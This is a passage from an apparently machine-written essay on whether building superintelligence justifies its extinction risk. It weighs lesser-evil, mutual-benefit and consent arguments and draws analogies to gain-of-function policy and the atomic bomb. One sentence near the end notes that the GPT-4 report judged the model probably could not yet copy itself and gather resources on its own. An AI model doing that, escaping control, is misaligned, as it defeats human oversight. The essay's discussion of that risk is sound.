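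More than half of that total comes from AI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics together account for only about 8 per cent over the century. Ord's 10 per cent for AI combines a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. On his figures, building such a system would mean taking a 20 per cent risk to remove an 8 per cent one, even if success completely ended both dangers. These are rough judgements, and the pandemic figure is probably too low because it leaves out disasters from which humanity would recover. But they would have to be badly wrong for a lesser-evil argument to succeed at today's level of risk.

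At a risk of 2 per cent, the launch would avert about four times the harm it risked, which is close to the five-to-one ratio in the trolley case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named 2 per cent as the greatest chance of extinction he would accept for advanced AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, declines to name his own limit for this "Faust parameter", as Aaronson calls it, but thinks the present risk is far above that limit. He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If every new model carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them.

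A lesser-evil argument also fails if something less dangerous would avert the harm. Shulman and Thornley list several measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget and related proposals: better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories, and forensic methods for tracing engineered pathogens to their makers. The equipment and vaccines would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, while forensics would deter only attackers who care about being caught. To prevent a war, governments would instead need arms control, reliable warning systems and ways to talk in a crisis. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on such protection, even if future generations count for nothing. These measures would not remove all the danger, but only the remaining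 danger can help justify the AI project. If they halved the 8 per cent, a launch at 2 per cent would avert only twice the harm it risked, and many people would not kill one person to save two.

### Whether the people at risk would also gain

A soldier killed in a preventive strike on his barracks gains nothing from it, but the people an AI project endangers might also benefit, because the system that might kill them might instead cure their diseases and protect them from pandemics. If the project improves each person's prospects, its supporters can say that they are not sacrificing anyone for the sake of others. We accept many risks for this reason. A speeding ambulance endangers healthy pedestrians, but the danger to each is tiny, and any of them may need an ambulance one day.

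The argument from shared benefit is better than the defensive one. It is strongest for threats that have no attacker, such as a natural pandemic, because protection against them would benefit nearly everybody. A government that builds AI to defeat a rival can point to an enemy, but it can hardly claim that the project benefits the rival's citizens. The more it seeks an advantage over them, the more it needs some other reason for putting them at risk.

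Whether the project is good for someone also depends on the alternative. Suppose the risk of a launch is 20 per cent today and research removes a tenth of it each year, so it is about 7 per cent in ten years. A woman of 20 has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch today. She has about a 99 per cent chance of living another ten years, and so a 92 per cent chance of both living that long and surviving a launch then. A man of 85 may have only one chance in five of living ten more years, so waiting would reduce his chance from 80 per cent to 19. Launching today is therefore much better for him than waiting, but worse for her.

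Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since old people love their grandchildren and young people love their grandparents. This may be right about the total, but it does not help the individuals who lose. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and most of them would do better to wait. Parents may consent to an operation on a child, but they are supposed to do so for the child's good, not a grandparent's.

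People may also reject a gamble that improves their prospects on average. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus. His models allow for some of this caution, but they cannot allow for someone who does not want to live 1,400 years, or who cares more about humanity's survival than about her own lifespan. Such a person does not gain from the project by her own standards.

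### A patient who can refuse

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but patients normally choose their operations. In English law a competent adult may refuse an operation even if she will die without it, and a surgeon who operates anyway commits an assault, however good the results. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected online that the analogy ignores the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that his analysis could inform decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but in making it Bostrom concedes that the analysis does not give anyone permission to operate.

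Surgeons may sometimes operate without consent, for example when a patient arrives unconscious and will die within the hour without surgery. They have to guess what she would want because they cannot ask her. Supporters of launching AI early cannot use this exception for most people, because most people could answer if asked.

Häggström illustrates the point with a taxi ride. You are riding with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. He then compares the driver with the head of an AI company who is about to release a powerful new model without asking the people it puts at risk. The model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but far more lives are at stake, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk.

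Häggström discusses a problem with asking eight billion people for consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that if each person could veto a large project, nobody could carry one out. If people cannot veto it, they cannot opt out, and Hansson would not call the result informed consent. Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks no country has yet held such an election. In his later essay on Bostrom, he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

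Majority approval would give the project much better authority than a company's board can, but it would not by itself justify imposing the risk on people who refuse. Suppose that 70 per cent of the world agreed to a launch with a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone. The other 2.4 billion people would have refused, and the expected number of deaths among them would be 120 million. The supporters' consent covers only the risk to themselves. The lesser-evil argument would have to justify the risk to everyone else, just as it has to justify killing soldiers who are not liable in a preventive strike.

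Refusing to accept the risk of building superintelligence also has victims. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could complain that healthy people are taking away her only chance. Bostrom is right to count her interest, which is serious, but it gives her only a limited claim on other people. A dying man may take an experimental drug that will probably kill him, if his doctors agree, but he may not make his neighbours take it with him. They might be obliged to accept a small risk for his sake, as pedestrians do when an ambulance passes. It is much harder to see how people could be obliged to accept a several per cent chance of human extinction for the sake of the dying.

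The mutual-benefit argument also assumes that the builders want to benefit the people they endanger. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) contends that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total wellbeing and might give humans no special priority if AI systems could be happier. It quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of people in the AI industry are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Much of the essay's evidence is friendships, marriages and past membership of one social movement, which are weak evidence of what anybody would do. The essay accepts that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but its central concern does not depend on such extreme motives. A developer who would accept extra danger to humanity for the sake of future digital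 minds cannot justify that danger as worthwhile for the people who bear it.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Governments have already faced a version of this choice. Some scientists make pathogens more dangerous in the hope of learning to recognise and counter a pandemic before one arises naturally or an enemy starts one. As with AI, nobody is liable to defensive harm, and the whole world bears the risk of an accident but might also benefit.

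The public argument began in 2011, after experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used records of accidental infections in American high-containment laboratories to estimate the chance that such work would cause a pandemic. They put it at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1 and a 10 per cent chance of starting one. Since a pandemic could kill millions or even a billion people, they estimated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

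Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments, replied that these records came from laboratories with weaker precautions than his own. He calculated that a pandemic would be expected less than once in billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not accept his estimate. Experts in the same field therefore disagreed by a factor of many millions about a kind of laboratory that already existed. No one should expect estimates of the transition risk to be more reliable, since they concern a machine that does not exist. A very low estimate from the person who wants to do the work also deserves particular scrutiny, though it may be correct.

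The U.S. government paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 with extra review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend work that might be dangerous, and on 20 July 2026 the White House approved a stricter policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) starts from the premise that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it now defines by the harm that could result rather than mainly by a list of pathogens. Projects that might fall under the ban can receive funding only after a risk-benefit analysis and a review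 by an independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

Reactions to the new gain-of-function policy were mixed. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The Chinese news site Huxiu quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as worrying that it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so some of the caution seems misplaced.

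Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, defends the policy against W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who argued in the Baltimore Sun that the United States needs this kind of research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson, a virologist, thinks scientists have a duty to study dangerous viruses that exist in nature, but he distinguishes this from making new ones. When people caught the Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship, earlier work on the natural virus let scientists reassure the public that it spreads between people only with difficulty. He challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from making a virus more dangerous.

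The challenge does not prove that such research is useless, since knowledge can help in ways that are hard to trace. But it rightly puts the burden on anyone who wants to endanger the public for its own protection to provide evidence of that protection. Supporters of an early launch can point to useful AI systems that already exist, but not to one that has prevented a pandemic or a war, and they are asking people to accept a risk because they expect future systems to do so.

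The policy would be a poor model for AI in one respect, because it mostly works by withholding federal money and companies pay for most advanced AI. According to Huxiu, the government would need a new law from Congress to control privately funded work. The policy's independent review is easier to copy. A biologist who wants federal money for such work must now persuade people who do not share his interest in the result, while no AI developer has to satisfy an equivalent body before endangering the public.

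### The atomic bomb

The Allied atomic bomb project had a far better defensive case at the start than any AI project has today. German scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that bombs of a new type were possible. Within weeks Germany invaded Poland. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, wrote in 1940 that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon and that the best defence would be to have one too. The enemy was known, had begun a war of aggression and might well have been building the bomb. If the Allies had waited until a nuclear attack was imminent, they would have started years too late.

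In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb, which removed the original reason for building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the weapon's design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, only to deter Hitler, and he left in December. Hardly any of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work went faster than ever, and the first test took place in July. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building a nuclear weapon. By the end of the year the bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians.

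Defenders of the decision now argued that the bomb would end the war with Japan sooner and save more lives than it took. Historians still dispute that argument, but even if it is correct, it differs from the project's original justification and concerned different victims. Rotblat later recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they thought the bomb would save American soldiers, some because they worried about their careers, and many because they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Most were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

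The Trinity nuclear test imposed a risk on the whole world. Häggström recounts that some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work on the question "highly desirable". The test had already gone ahead by then, and nobody had asked anyone outside the project, including people in neutral countries, whether they accepted the risk. Häggström finds a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own but called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. The physicists were in a much better position, because they were applying well-understood laws to a single event, and later work confirmed that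 ignition was impossible.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity* rejects the comparison between general AI and the atomic bomb because AI could do humanity enormous good. The difference is real and supports the argument from mutual benefit, but it would also make an AI project harder to stop. If a weapon meant only to deter Germany could outlast the German threat, even more people will have reasons to continue a project after its defensive purpose has gone when it is also expected to bring medicine and great wealth.

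A government that builds AI out of fear of a rival could guard against continuing after that fear proves unfounded. It could decide beforehand what evidence about the rival would lead it to stop, and give someone outside the project the power to act on that evidence. The Manhattan Project's intelligence service found out in time that Germany had no bomb, but the project's leaders never treated the news as a reason to reconsider.
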